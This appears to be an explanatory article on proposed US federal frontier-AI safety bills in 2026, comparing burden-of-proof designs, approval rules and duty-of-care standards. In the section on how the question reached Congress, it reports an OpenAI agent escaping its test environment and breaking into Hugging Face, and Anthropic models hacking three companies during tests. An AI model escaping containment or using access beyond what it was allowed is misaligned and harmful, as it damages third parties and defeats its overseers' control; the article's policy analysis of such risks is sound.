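# Proposed US Federal Laws That Would Make AI Developers Prove Their Safety Measures

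## What it means to put the burden of proof on AI developers

In 2026, members of Congress proposed several bills and drafts that would require developers of the most capable AI models to show that they have taken adequate steps against catastrophic harm. None had become law by 4 December 2026. No federal statute requires a developer to convince anyone that a model is safe before releasing it, and supporters of the proposals often say they want to put the burden of proof on the developer. Aviation already works roughly this way. Regulators treat an aircraft system as invalid until its maker demonstrates otherwise, while AI companies deploy first and answer questions if something goes wrong. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), a paper on aircraft certification, proposes applying the aviation rule to high-stakes AI.

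"Burden of proof" covers several legal choices, though, and two bills that both shift it can lead to opposite results for the same model.

### Which companies and which harms

Most of the proposals cover only frontier models, the most capable general AI models, which they identify by the amount of computation used in training. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning toward the total. A New York State Senate bill text and the federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 use the same figure. The 2025 bill sets the threshold deliberately high to leave routine commercial AI alone, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier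 AI*. Computation is an attractive measure because it is easy to count before any testing, but it is only a proxy for danger. Better training methods can produce the same abilities with less computation, and the FRONTIER Act would let the responsible official raise the threshold but not lower it.

Money thresholds narrow the group further. A frontier developer is any company that has trained a frontier model or begun to train one. The FRONTIER Act's heavier duties apply only to "large" developers, which had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the preceding 36 months. The heaviest duties apply to "very large" developers, which had revenues above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. An earlier draft by the same two sponsors set the threshold at $500 million in gross revenue, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption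 of state laws* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has suggested $500 million a year in AI revenue or $1 billion a year in AI research spending, as the law firm Baker Botts explains in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Because either would be enough, Anthropic's test would cover a richly funded laboratory that sells almost nothing, while the other two would not. Representative Scott Franklin justified such limits in the press release from Rep. Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, saying that the bill should reach only "the handful of companies" at the frontier and leave startups alone.

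The proposals define catastrophic risk in much the same way, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. California's statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, uses these figures, and so does Anthropic's draft bill, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). The FRONTIER Act also requires that the harm result from the model doing one of three things: giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or what would be a serious crime; or evading the control of its developer or user. Slow and diffuse harms, such as lost jobs or biased hiring, do not count.

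The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, knows more about testing these models than any other government body. It evaluates models through partnerships with the leading developers. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI's director left in July after three months and that the head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology took over as acting director. Any law that gives CAISI large new duties would therefore be giving them to an office without a permanent director.

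### Two burdens, a standard and a default

The burden of production is the duty to present evidence, and the burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker. Whoever carries the burden of persuasion loses when the evidence is inconclusive. The two burdens can fall on different parties. In some US jurisdictions, according to the evidence-law text *§ 4.05 Key Points*, a defendant claiming self-defense must first produce some evidence of it, and the prosecution must then persuade the court that it was not self-defense. Judges need such rules because they cannot leave a case undecided. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) calls the burden of proof a mechanism for managing uncertainty. That is the most useful way to think of it here, because it is usually uncertain what a new model can do.

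American courts usually place the burden of persuasion on the party seeking relief. In *Schaffer v. Weast*, a 2005 case about the education of a disabled child, the U.S. Supreme Court refused to shift that burden to the school district, even though doing so might have encouraged districts to prepare better education plans. Congress had not called for the shift, but courts comply when it does. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026) gives the example of patents on manufacturing processes. A patent holder can rarely see inside a rival's factory, so once it makes a threshold showing, the rival must prove that it used a different process. The paper proposes similar treatment for AI training in copyright disputes, because only the developer holds the records. Developers have much the same control over the records of their safety tests.

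The burden of proof is separate from the standard of proof, which is how convincing the evidence must be. The ordinary standard in American civil cases is preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not; "clear and convincing evidence" is a higher standard. In *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), a food distributor had the burden of proving that its sales staff were exempt from overtime pay. The lower courts required clear and convincing evidence, but the Supreme Court unanimously held that a preponderance was enough. Although the employees had argued that employers control much of the evidence, the Court did not think this justified a higher standard when the statute did not specify one. So a law that put the burden of proof on AI developers in court without specifying a standard would probably require them to show only that their claim is more likely true than false.

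The last element is the default outcome, which is what happens to a model if nobody proves anything or the regulator does not act in time. It can matter more than the other elements, because regulators are often late and the available evidence may not settle the question.

These choices vary from one provision of the FRONTIER Act to another. Large developers would have to produce evidence by publishing a safety framework, their written plan for identifying, testing for and reducing catastrophic risks, and by hiring an outside auditor every year. But if the commerce secretary issued an emergency order against a model, the secretary would have to demonstrate at the developer's hearing that "adequate evidence" supports it. People who sue an independent verification organization, a private body that the government licenses to check developers' safety measures, would have to prove willful misconduct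 by clear and convincing evidence. A provisional emergency order would lapse after 45 days at the latest, and a final one after 90 days unless the secretary made a fresh finding, so the developer could carry on if the government did nothing.

### What each default costs

An example with invented numbers shows why the default matters. Suppose developers finish 1,000 frontier models, of which 20 are dangerous, and nobody yet knows which. Testing sorts them as follows.

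| Test result | Dangerous models | Safe models |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as dangerous | 10 | 0 |
| Cleared as safe | 0 | 686 |
| Inconclusive | 10 | 294 |
| Total | 20 | 980 |

The burden of proof matters only for the 304 models with inconclusive evidence, because flagged models stay off the market and cleared ones are released whoever has the burden. If the law lets developers release those 304, 10 dangerous models reach the market. If the law blocks them, no dangerous models are released, but 294 safe ones are delayed.

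Releasing costs 10 times as much as one dangerous release, and blocking costs 294 times as much as delaying one safe model. Blocking is therefore worthwhile when a dangerous release costs more than 29.4 times as much as delaying a safe model. If every dangerous release causes exactly $1 billion in damage, the minimum in the bills, blocking is worthwhile only if the average delay costs less than about $34 million. If the typical disaster is far larger than that minimum, much longer delays would be worthwhile.

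The 29.4 figure depends heavily on quantities that nobody can measure well. If 5 models in 1,000 were dangerous instead of 20, and the tests performed as before, it would rise to about 119. If better tests left only a tenth of the safe models with inconclusive results, 98 would wait instead of 294, and the figure would drop to 9.8. The table also leaves out the default's effect on how good the tests become. A developer that must wait while the evidence is inconclusive has a much stronger reason to pay for better tests than one that may release.

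In the example, 294 of the 304 models with inconclusive results, or 97 percent, are safe. If a developer had to prove by a preponderance of the evidence that its model is safe, and bare probability counted as proof, it could cite that percentage and win every time, even with the 10 dangerous models, so moving the burden of persuasion would change nothing. To hold such models back, a law must set a higher standard of proof or change what the developer has to prove, for instance by requiring it to show that particular tests found no problems.

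### How the question reached Congress

Official attitudes began to change before any of the summer's incidents. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the shift to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's unusual ability to find and exploit software weaknesses. Obernolte and Trahan had released a draft by early June.

During a test, an OpenAI agent, a program that uses AI models to carry out tasks on its own, escaped its isolated environment and broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI software. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July and said it had intentionally left safeguards off during the test. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies in security tests, after a misunderstanding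 with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. Lau and colleagues also cite several bills introduced that month, including one on testing before deployment and one that would require developers to remain able to shut down their systems.

The incidents disclosed so far came nowhere near the legal definition of a catastrophe. Baker Botts notes that they involved neither $1 billion in damage nor widespread deaths. They still matter for the design of a law because they happened in testing. A rule that applies only when a model goes on sale would not have covered the OpenAI case, which involved an unreleased prototype. The FRONTIER Act's emergency powers would cover internal deployment, meaning a developer's use of a model inside the company.

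In September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned, warning that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Leaders of some of the largest AI companies then called for the industry to slow down, and AI-related stocks fell worldwide, as Reuters reported in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). On 16 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups wrote to the Senate's leaders, citing the summer's incidents as grounds for binding standards set by the government rather than the companies. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation did more than anything else to build support in Congress.

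Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats in the elections of 3 November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In one exit poll, cited by the law firm Crowell & Moring in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The poll is weaker evidence of a mandate than the 56 percent figure suggests, because the question combined AI with data centers, which many people oppose for their effect on local power and water. Wiblin also ranks AI only fourth or fifth among the causes of the result.

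Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so even if all the Democrats agree, they will need four Republicans. The president can then veto the bill, and President Trump has suggested that he would not sign new rules for AI. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives when everyone votes. Based on the November numbers, that means at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House. Wiblin thinks supporters can probably get 60 Senate votes but can't override a veto unless there is another shock. He thinks provisions have a better chance if they are attached to bills that a president can hardly refuse to sign, such as the annual defense bill.

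When the new Congress convenes in January 2027, every bill that the old one has not passed lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it and send it back through committee. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote in December, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no action on the bill since it went to committee on 23 July. Trahan has been reworking the text and may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Lau and colleagues write, so the version that returns in January may differ from the one that lapses. The new leadership has not settled who will handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, had left open the possibility of a select House panel on AI, and some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdictions.

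### Six approaches and one hard case

The proposals take six approaches. The first is proof on request, which would let the commerce secretary ask a developer to show that it is taking reasonable precautions. Senate negotiators discussed this in September. The second is approval before release, which makes a developer wait for the government's decision before it puts a model on the market. The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act take up different forms of this. The third, the FRONTIER Act's main method, requires developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and let outsiders audit them. The fourth is liability, which lets developers decide whether to release a model but makes them pay for harm afterward. One House Democrat has floated a draft to make suits over AI harm easier, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The fifth is a ban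 on certain systems, as in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. The sixth is voluntary commitments by companies, which Trump prefers, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*.

The next five sections each describe an approach and apply it to the same case. A developer has finished training a frontier model and wants to release it. The developer's tests do not show that the model would help a novice make a pathogen, but they do not rule it out. Such a result is quite likely because, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes, experts have no agreed method for measuring a model's biological capabilities.

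## Proof of reasonable precautions on request: the Senate proposal

In the summer and autumn of 2026, three senators tried to write a bill that would make developers justify their precautions whenever the government asked. They were John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), they had published no text by 14 September, and none has surfaced since. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reported most of the terms on 11 September, and Reuters reported the commerce secretary's proposed powers three days later. All the reported terms come from unnamed sources.

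| Element | Reported terms | Who described them |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Developers of the most advanced models must design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks | Two Senate aides (the goal comes from one of them) |
| Proof on request | The commerce secretary may ask a developer to show that it is taking reasonable steps | A Senate aide and a lobbyist |
| Government auditors | The secretary may send auditors to test products | A Senate aide and a lobbyist |
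| Power to block | The government may stop the release of a model it deems unsafe, and the company may go to federal court | A Senate aide and another person familiar with the talks |
| State laws | States may not enforce their own laws on certain AI risks, such as help with nuclear or biological weapons | Two Senate aides |

Nobody described a waiting period before release, so a developer could apparently put a model on the market first and answer questions later.

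The senators' own statements are less specific and don't mention a duty of care or a power to request proof. Cruz wrote on X that he was working on "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. The table lists what negotiators were considering in one week of September, and any of it may have changed.

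Two copies of the 14 September Reuters story differ on whether the secretary would request "proof" or "evidence" of reasonable steps. The reporter's wording does not determine the legal standard, but the senators would have to decide whether the developer would bear only the burden of production, which would leave the government to show that the precautions fell short, or the burden of persuasion as well.

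### How the talks stalled

The three senators were close to a deal in July, but disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, a summary of reporting by the Capitol Hill outlet Punchbowl. Anthropic wanted the bill to require public disclosures about risks and objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing injunction power. Stan writes that Cruz also cancelled a committee vote before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. Klobuchar nevertheless promised on 30 July that she and Thune would move "immediately" after the recess (Whitford, 2026, *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor*).

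On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported progress. A day later, Semafor's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go. Much of the dispute concerned who would run the safety tests. Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, wanted experts at the national laboratories to test whether the most powerful models could aid cyberattacks or the development of biological or nuclear weapons. Her version would make testing compulsory, whereas the reported terms would let the secretary decide whether to send auditors.

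By 29 September the talks had stalled. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, quoted Cruz as saying that there was no bipartisan agreement and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election. Cantwell published six principles of her own on 7 October, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). Thune and Cruz will lose control of the Senate's agenda in January. Cruz still hopes that the parties can find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. As of 4 December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no consensus on the core ideas for a law, or on whether it should displace state rules.

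### What "reasonable" means

Reuters could not determine what would qualify as "reasonable" under the proposal. Negligence law offers a starting point. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York Harbor, hit a tanker and sank while the attendant who should have been aboard was ashore. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability of an accident (P), the loss it would cause (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is negligent when

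B < P × L

Suppose that misuse of a model would cause $1 billion in damage, the minimum in most of the bills. If the probability of that misuse is 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is $10,000, and the developer has no duty to spend more than that to prevent it. If the probability is 1 in 100, the developer should be willing to spend up to $10 million. These limits apply to a precaution that removes the risk entirely. One that only halves a 1-in-100 risk is worth up to $5 million.

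The two probabilities lead to duties that differ by a factor of a thousand. Nobody can say with much confidence which is closer to the truth for a new model, because no AI model has yet caused a disaster on this scale, whereas barge owners had years of harbor accidents to learn from.

The formula still gives some guidance when P is uncertain. If a developer's experts consider both estimates equally likely, the average probability is about 1 in 200, which justifies spending about $5 million. Nearly all of that comes from the pessimistic estimate, so the amount would depend heavily on whether the developer could dismiss it. L is just as uncertain. If a pandemic would cost $1 trillion, even a probability of 1 in 100,000 justifies spending $10 million.

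Courts rarely do this arithmetic. Judges usually tell juries that reasonable care is what a reasonably careful person would do in the circumstances. Hand himself conceded in a 1949 case that only the cost of care can ever be put into numbers, and that often even this cost cannot be.

In an ordinary negligence suit, the injured party has to show that the defendant failed to take a worthwhile precaution. If the Senate bill put the burden of persuasion on the developer, the developer would have to show that it had taken every worthwhile precaution. Taken literally, that is impossible, because someone could always suggest another precaution, so a workable request would have to be specific. For instance, the secretary could ask why the developer did not remove certain virology papers from its training data, and the developer would have to show that doing so would have been too burdensome or achieved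 too little.

### California's three wordings

California legislators struggled with the same problem in 2024. The first version of SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, exempted a developer from most of its duties if the developer made a "positive safety determination", meaning it could reasonably exclude the possibility that its model had a hazardous capability. Later versions dropped this exemption and required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that they would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. In August, Wiener replaced that requirement with a duty to take "reasonable care", as part of amendments that met several of Anthropic's requests.

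The change in wording matters most when tests are inconclusive. A developer whose tests cannot rule out that its model would help someone develop a pathogen could not have made a positive safety determination. It might not have been able to give reasonable assurance either, since that requires good grounds for believing the risk is acceptable. But it could have taken reasonable care, because that standard concerns only what the developer did. Running good tests and installing sensible safeguards would satisfy it, even if nobody knows whether the model is dangerous. The "reasonable precautions" in the Senate talks resemble reasonable care, the weakest of the three standards.

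Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 despite its softer wording. He wrote that it would apply "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of large systems and that smaller models could be equally or even more dangerous, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *California, New York Could Become First States to Enact Laws*. His objection about smaller models applies to any law that selects models by the computation used in training. The Senate bill would apply to models with the most advanced capabilities, Rozen reported. If senators defined those models by what they can do, they would avoid this problem, but someone would have to test a model to find out whether the law covers it.

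### Senator Blackburn's duty of care

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, proposes a different duty of care in the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages that she released in March 2026. According to MeriTalk's summary, developers of AI chatbots would have to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm to users that arises from how the system is designed to operate. Blackburn (2026), in *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Aims to Establish National Safety Standards*, presents the duty mainly as a protection for children and gives examples such as chatbots that encourage users to commit suicide.

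A violation would count as an unfair or deceptive practice under the Federal Trade Commission Act, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (2026). That suggests ordinary enforcement, in which the government has to show that the company broke the rule. None of the summaries mentions a duty to prove anything on request. The chatbot duty is also not a natural fit for catastrophic risk, because if someone uses a chatbot to make a pathogen, the user is the attacker and the victims are other people. Blackburn's draft separately requires certain developers to submit the most advanced systems to the Department of Energy for testing.

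### Arguments for and against

The main attraction of a duty to take reasonable precautions is that it becomes stricter without a new act of Congress. A statute that lists particular tests will be out of date within a year or two. Under a duty of care, a developer that ignores a cheap and effective new safeguard is no longer taking reasonable precautions, even if that safeguard didn't exist when the law passed.

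Requiring proof on request also avoids a queue, because developers can release a model without waiting for the government to finish reviewing it. A small staff can then examine a few worrying models closely instead of skimming all of them. A statute would also give developers some idea of what to expect. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its Fable 5 model. Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. It restored global access nineteen days after the order. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that only legislation can provide a lasting public process for such decisions.

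Critics can fairly say that "reasonable" is too vague for developers to plan around. Homeland Security Newswire reports that Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association called California's 2025 bill on frontier AI "untethered to measurable standards". That bill at least specified documents that developers had to publish. Drivers, engineers and manufacturers manage with the same vague duty, as defenders can point out, but they have thousands of court decisions about cars and machines to guide them. Frontier AI has no such record, and the law is meant to prevent the disasters that would create one. The Commerce Department could fill part of the gap by publishing its requests and its decisions on developers' answers, with trade secrets removed. Without something like that, each developer would learn only from its own dealings with the department.

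A second weakness is that developers have to prove something only when the secretary asks. They might still prepare, just as taxpayers keep receipts even though few are audited, if requests are reasonably likely and a bad answer has serious consequences. But the reports mention no penalty apart from the power to block a release. The secretary also serves a president who has said that existing powers are adequate, and so might never ask. Congress could fix this by requiring the secretary to request proof for every frontier model at a set time, such as a month before release.

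Overriding state law makes this weakness more serious. California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks whether or not an official asks. If the federal law overrode that requirement and the secretary made no requests, developers would have to show less than they do now.

Courts and officials might still treat whatever the leading companies already do as reasonable. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm off the New Jersey coast after missing weather warnings, because they had no working radio receivers. Most tug owners did not supply receivers either, but Hand held the owners liable because an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. Courts still accept custom as evidence, but it does not settle the matter. It would be poor evidence here because only a handful of companies build frontier models, and they compete closely,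 so each helps to set the custom by which a court would judge it. Congress could guard against this by stating in the bill that following industry practice is not a sufficient defense.

### The pathogen case

The developer in the hard case has a model that might help a novice make a pathogen. Under the reported terms, it could release the model without asking anyone's permission. If the secretary requested proof, the developer would send its test results and describe its safeguards, perhaps in a safety case, which is a structured argument that the model is acceptably safe. Government auditors could run their own tests, but they too would have no agreed method for measuring biological capabilities.

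The inconclusive result would not by itself count against the developer, which has to justify only its precautions. The dispute would be over what else it should have done. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a controlled study of how much the model helps novices would cost $2 million and a six-month delay would cost $300 million. If the possible loss is $1 billion, the study is worth its cost if acting on the results would cut the probability of disaster by more than 1 in 500. The delay would have to cut it by more than 30 percentage points, which hardly anyone would claim. If the possible loss is $1 trillion, the delay is worth its cost if it cuts the probability by more than 3 in 10,000.

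An official who reasoned from the $1 billion minimum would therefore demand filters, monitoring and further tests, but almost never a delay. An official who considered the losses from a severe pandemic could reasonably demand that the developer wait. The bill could specify which losses count, but nothing reported so far suggests that it does. If the developer refused to wait, the secretary could only declare the model unsafe and block it, and the outcome in court could depend on which side had the burden of proof.

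## Approval before a model is released

Under an approval rule, a developer must satisfy the government before releasing a frontier model. If the evidence is inconclusive or the official in charge never decides, the model can't be released. Under the Senate proposal, it apparently could be released in either case.

Under a true approval rule, an official can refuse to let a developer release a model, and the developer cannot release it if the official does not answer in time. Several bills that sound like approval laws do not work this way. If no official can refuse, the law requires testing but leaves the decision to release to the developer. Merger law falls between the two. Large companies that want to merge must notify the government and wait, usually for 30 days, and can then go ahead unless officials ask for more information or go to court.

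*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the MONITOR Act with a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, both of which came out in the same week of December. The table compares them with an older Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. A dash marks a term that Hashim and colleagues left out of their comparison.

| | Risk Evaluation Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
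|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Release outside the company of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Release of an advanced model | Internal or external deployment of a frontier model |
| Evidence | Code, training data, model weights and other details, on request | Outside evaluations | The government's own tests |
| Examiner | Energy Department | Independent verification organizations, under a new Commerce Department regulator | Government evaluators inside the company |
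| Decision rule | The developer may release if it takes part and hands over what the department requests | No release without approval | The model must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary may block it |
| Deadline for a decision | None | — | — |
| Penalty | At least $1 million a day | — | Civil penalties |

### Testing that leaves release to the developer

The oldest of these bills before Congress, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, comes from Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. It would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing program, with some of the testing classified. Developers would have to take part and give the department whatever it needed, including a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

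A developer that refused could not release its model and would pay a fine of at least $1 million, with no maximum, for each day it violated the law. A company with $5 billion in annual revenue, the FRONTIER Act's threshold for very large developers, takes in about $13.7 million a day, so the minimum fine would be roughly 7 percent of its daily revenue. Some companies might pay the minimum to be first to market, though the actual fine could be much higher.

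The department would write a formal report on the risks it found, but it could not stop the release, even if those risks were serious. The ban on deployment would apply only to developers that stay out of the program or withhold material. In the terms of the first section, the developer would have a heavy burden of production but no burden of persuasion, because it must hand over evidence but need not convince the department that the model is safe. The sponsors say the program is meant to give Congress data. Within 360 days, the energy secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, which could include licensing. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

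Still, the secretary could use the power to request material to delay developers. The bill sets no deadline for the tests, so a secretary who kept asking for more could keep a developer out of compliance for months. It is also unclear whether a developer that must "participate" has to wait for the tests to finish.

The list of harms to test for is very broad, covering loss of control, weaponization, and significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets. A laboratory can examine whether a model helps with a weapon, but hardly how the model will affect wages.

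A framework from June 2026 has a similar gap. CAISI would have to evaluate each model before release but could not block its release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology concluded that such a requirement is binding only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

### A license for each release

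Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. It has the clearest approval rule of the three: independent verification organizations would evaluate a model, and the developer could not release it without the regulator's approval. This requirement goes well beyond the idea Schiff (2026) had praised in September in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, which was to have truly independent monitors inside AI companies who could report risks.

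Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked senators to create a licensing agency in 2023, and a 2024 bill in the U.S. Congress would have set up an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models. Support then moved toward published safety plans, which CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes as an emerging consensus.

How strict a license is depends on what the developer must show to get one. If the developer must show that a model is safe, hardly any frontier model will qualify, because nobody knows how to demonstrate that. Most will qualify if the developer only has to show that it ran certain tests and that the results stayed below set limits.

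A licensing law also has to define when a changed model counts as a new one, since developers keep adjusting their models after release. If every adjustment needed a license, the regulator would have far more cases than there are models, but if no adjustment did, a developer could get a license for a cautious version and then train it to be less cautious. Congress could require a new license only for changes that might increase a dangerous ability, but in practice the developer would usually judge which changes those are.

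### Government evaluators inside the company

Representatives Don Beyer (Democrat, Virginia), Sara Jacobs (Democrat, California) and Celeste Maloy (Republican, Utah) published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a draft about two weeks later. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the new bills. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use and before release. As they describe the draft, the commerce secretary could block a model but would have no duty to approve one. Whether a model could be released without a ruling would depend on how the government words its safety standards.

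The Hawley–Blumenthal bill defines deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody, so a company could use an untested model to run its own systems without breaking the bill's ban. Covering internal deployment closes this gap. But a rule on internal deployment might not have prevented the July break-in at Hugging Face, because the OpenAI agent escaped during a test. On-site evaluators might have objected to testing it with the safeguards off.

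The draft's most unusual provision would let CAISI require companies to set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development. A bound on inputs, such as computing power, is easy to check, but capabilities can grow faster than inputs as training methods improve. If a company may only double its training computation in a year but also doubles the efficiency of its training methods, the effect is the same as a fourfold increase in computation. A bound on capabilities addresses the danger more directly, but it requires a reliable way to measure them, and none exists for biology.

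CAISI could also require specified levels of meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues interpret this as allowing CAISI to ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors without people.

Most of these provisions would take effect only after 18 months, although the commerce secretary would have emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately. By comparison, about eight months passed between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos and the SAFE draft. Some delay is hard to avoid because CAISI would have to write standards and hire evaluators who understand frontier models. Congress could still shorten it by introducing the access and testing requirements before the binding standards.

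### Waiting periods, charters and other variants

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has moved toward supporting approval. Biometric Update reported that in 2025 he wanted Congress to make developers disclose their testing methods and publish risk plans before release. The outline he published on 30 November 2026 goes much further. Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough* that developers would have to assess risks before training a model or using it internally, and meet safety thresholds before proceeding. Independent evaluators would have "employee-like access", and the government could block models it considered unsafe.

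Amodei also suggested that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one. A 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait about six, but neither would limit how much better each generation could be. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, thinks the waiting periods are too short and would let progress accelerate dramatically. The SAFE draft's bounds on growth could limit the size of each improvement if CAISI found a way to measure it.

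Anthropic has lobbied for less than Amodei's essay proposes. Its October draft bill would allow the government to block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of catastrophic harm. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who agrees with many of Amodei's proposals, expects the company to keep opposing strong legislation, but says it could easily prove him wrong by backing a bill that would enact the essay's proposals.

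Senator Cantwell wants compulsory laboratory tests, but these would amount to approval only if somebody also had the power to act on the results. In September Senator Cruz blocked a bill that would have created an AI Safety Board with 45-day access to models. A fixed period like that works like merger review if the model can be released at the end unless an official objects. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a Secure AI Development Act, and Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a National AI Charter Act. In banking, a charter is permission for a company to operate. Chartering AI companies in the same way would let a regulator judge a developer's security and management once instead of starting again with each model, but the regulator would learn less about any particular model.

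### The argument for making developers wait

Developers currently decide for themselves when a model is ready, and the sponsors object to this. Maloy thinks developers "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before a model is widely used. Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other companies. Both statements are from the press release *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

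Schiff also told a technology conference in October that there is "too much profit motive" and too much of a collective action problem for voluntary safeguards to work, MeriTalk reported. A company that spends three extra months on tests may lose customers to one that doesn't. Requiring both to wait for the same regulator's approval would remove that disadvantage.

This is a good argument for binding rules, but it doesn't favor approval over mandatory audits, which would also bind every developer. The reason to prefer approval is that some releases are irreversible. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and the government can't recall the copies. The case for approval is weaker when a company offers a model only through its own servers, because the company can withdraw it quickly. Some risk remains even then, since a user might get what he needs for a weapon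 in the first week. Congress could reasonably require approval before a developer publishes weights, and require a shorter review, or none, for a model that the company can still switch off.

### Delay and the size of the agency

An approval rule delays good models as well as bad ones. In the first section's example, even the 686 models that passed the tests would have to wait while an official checked the results. Evaluators who already work inside a company could shorten that wait, since they would know the model before the developer applied.

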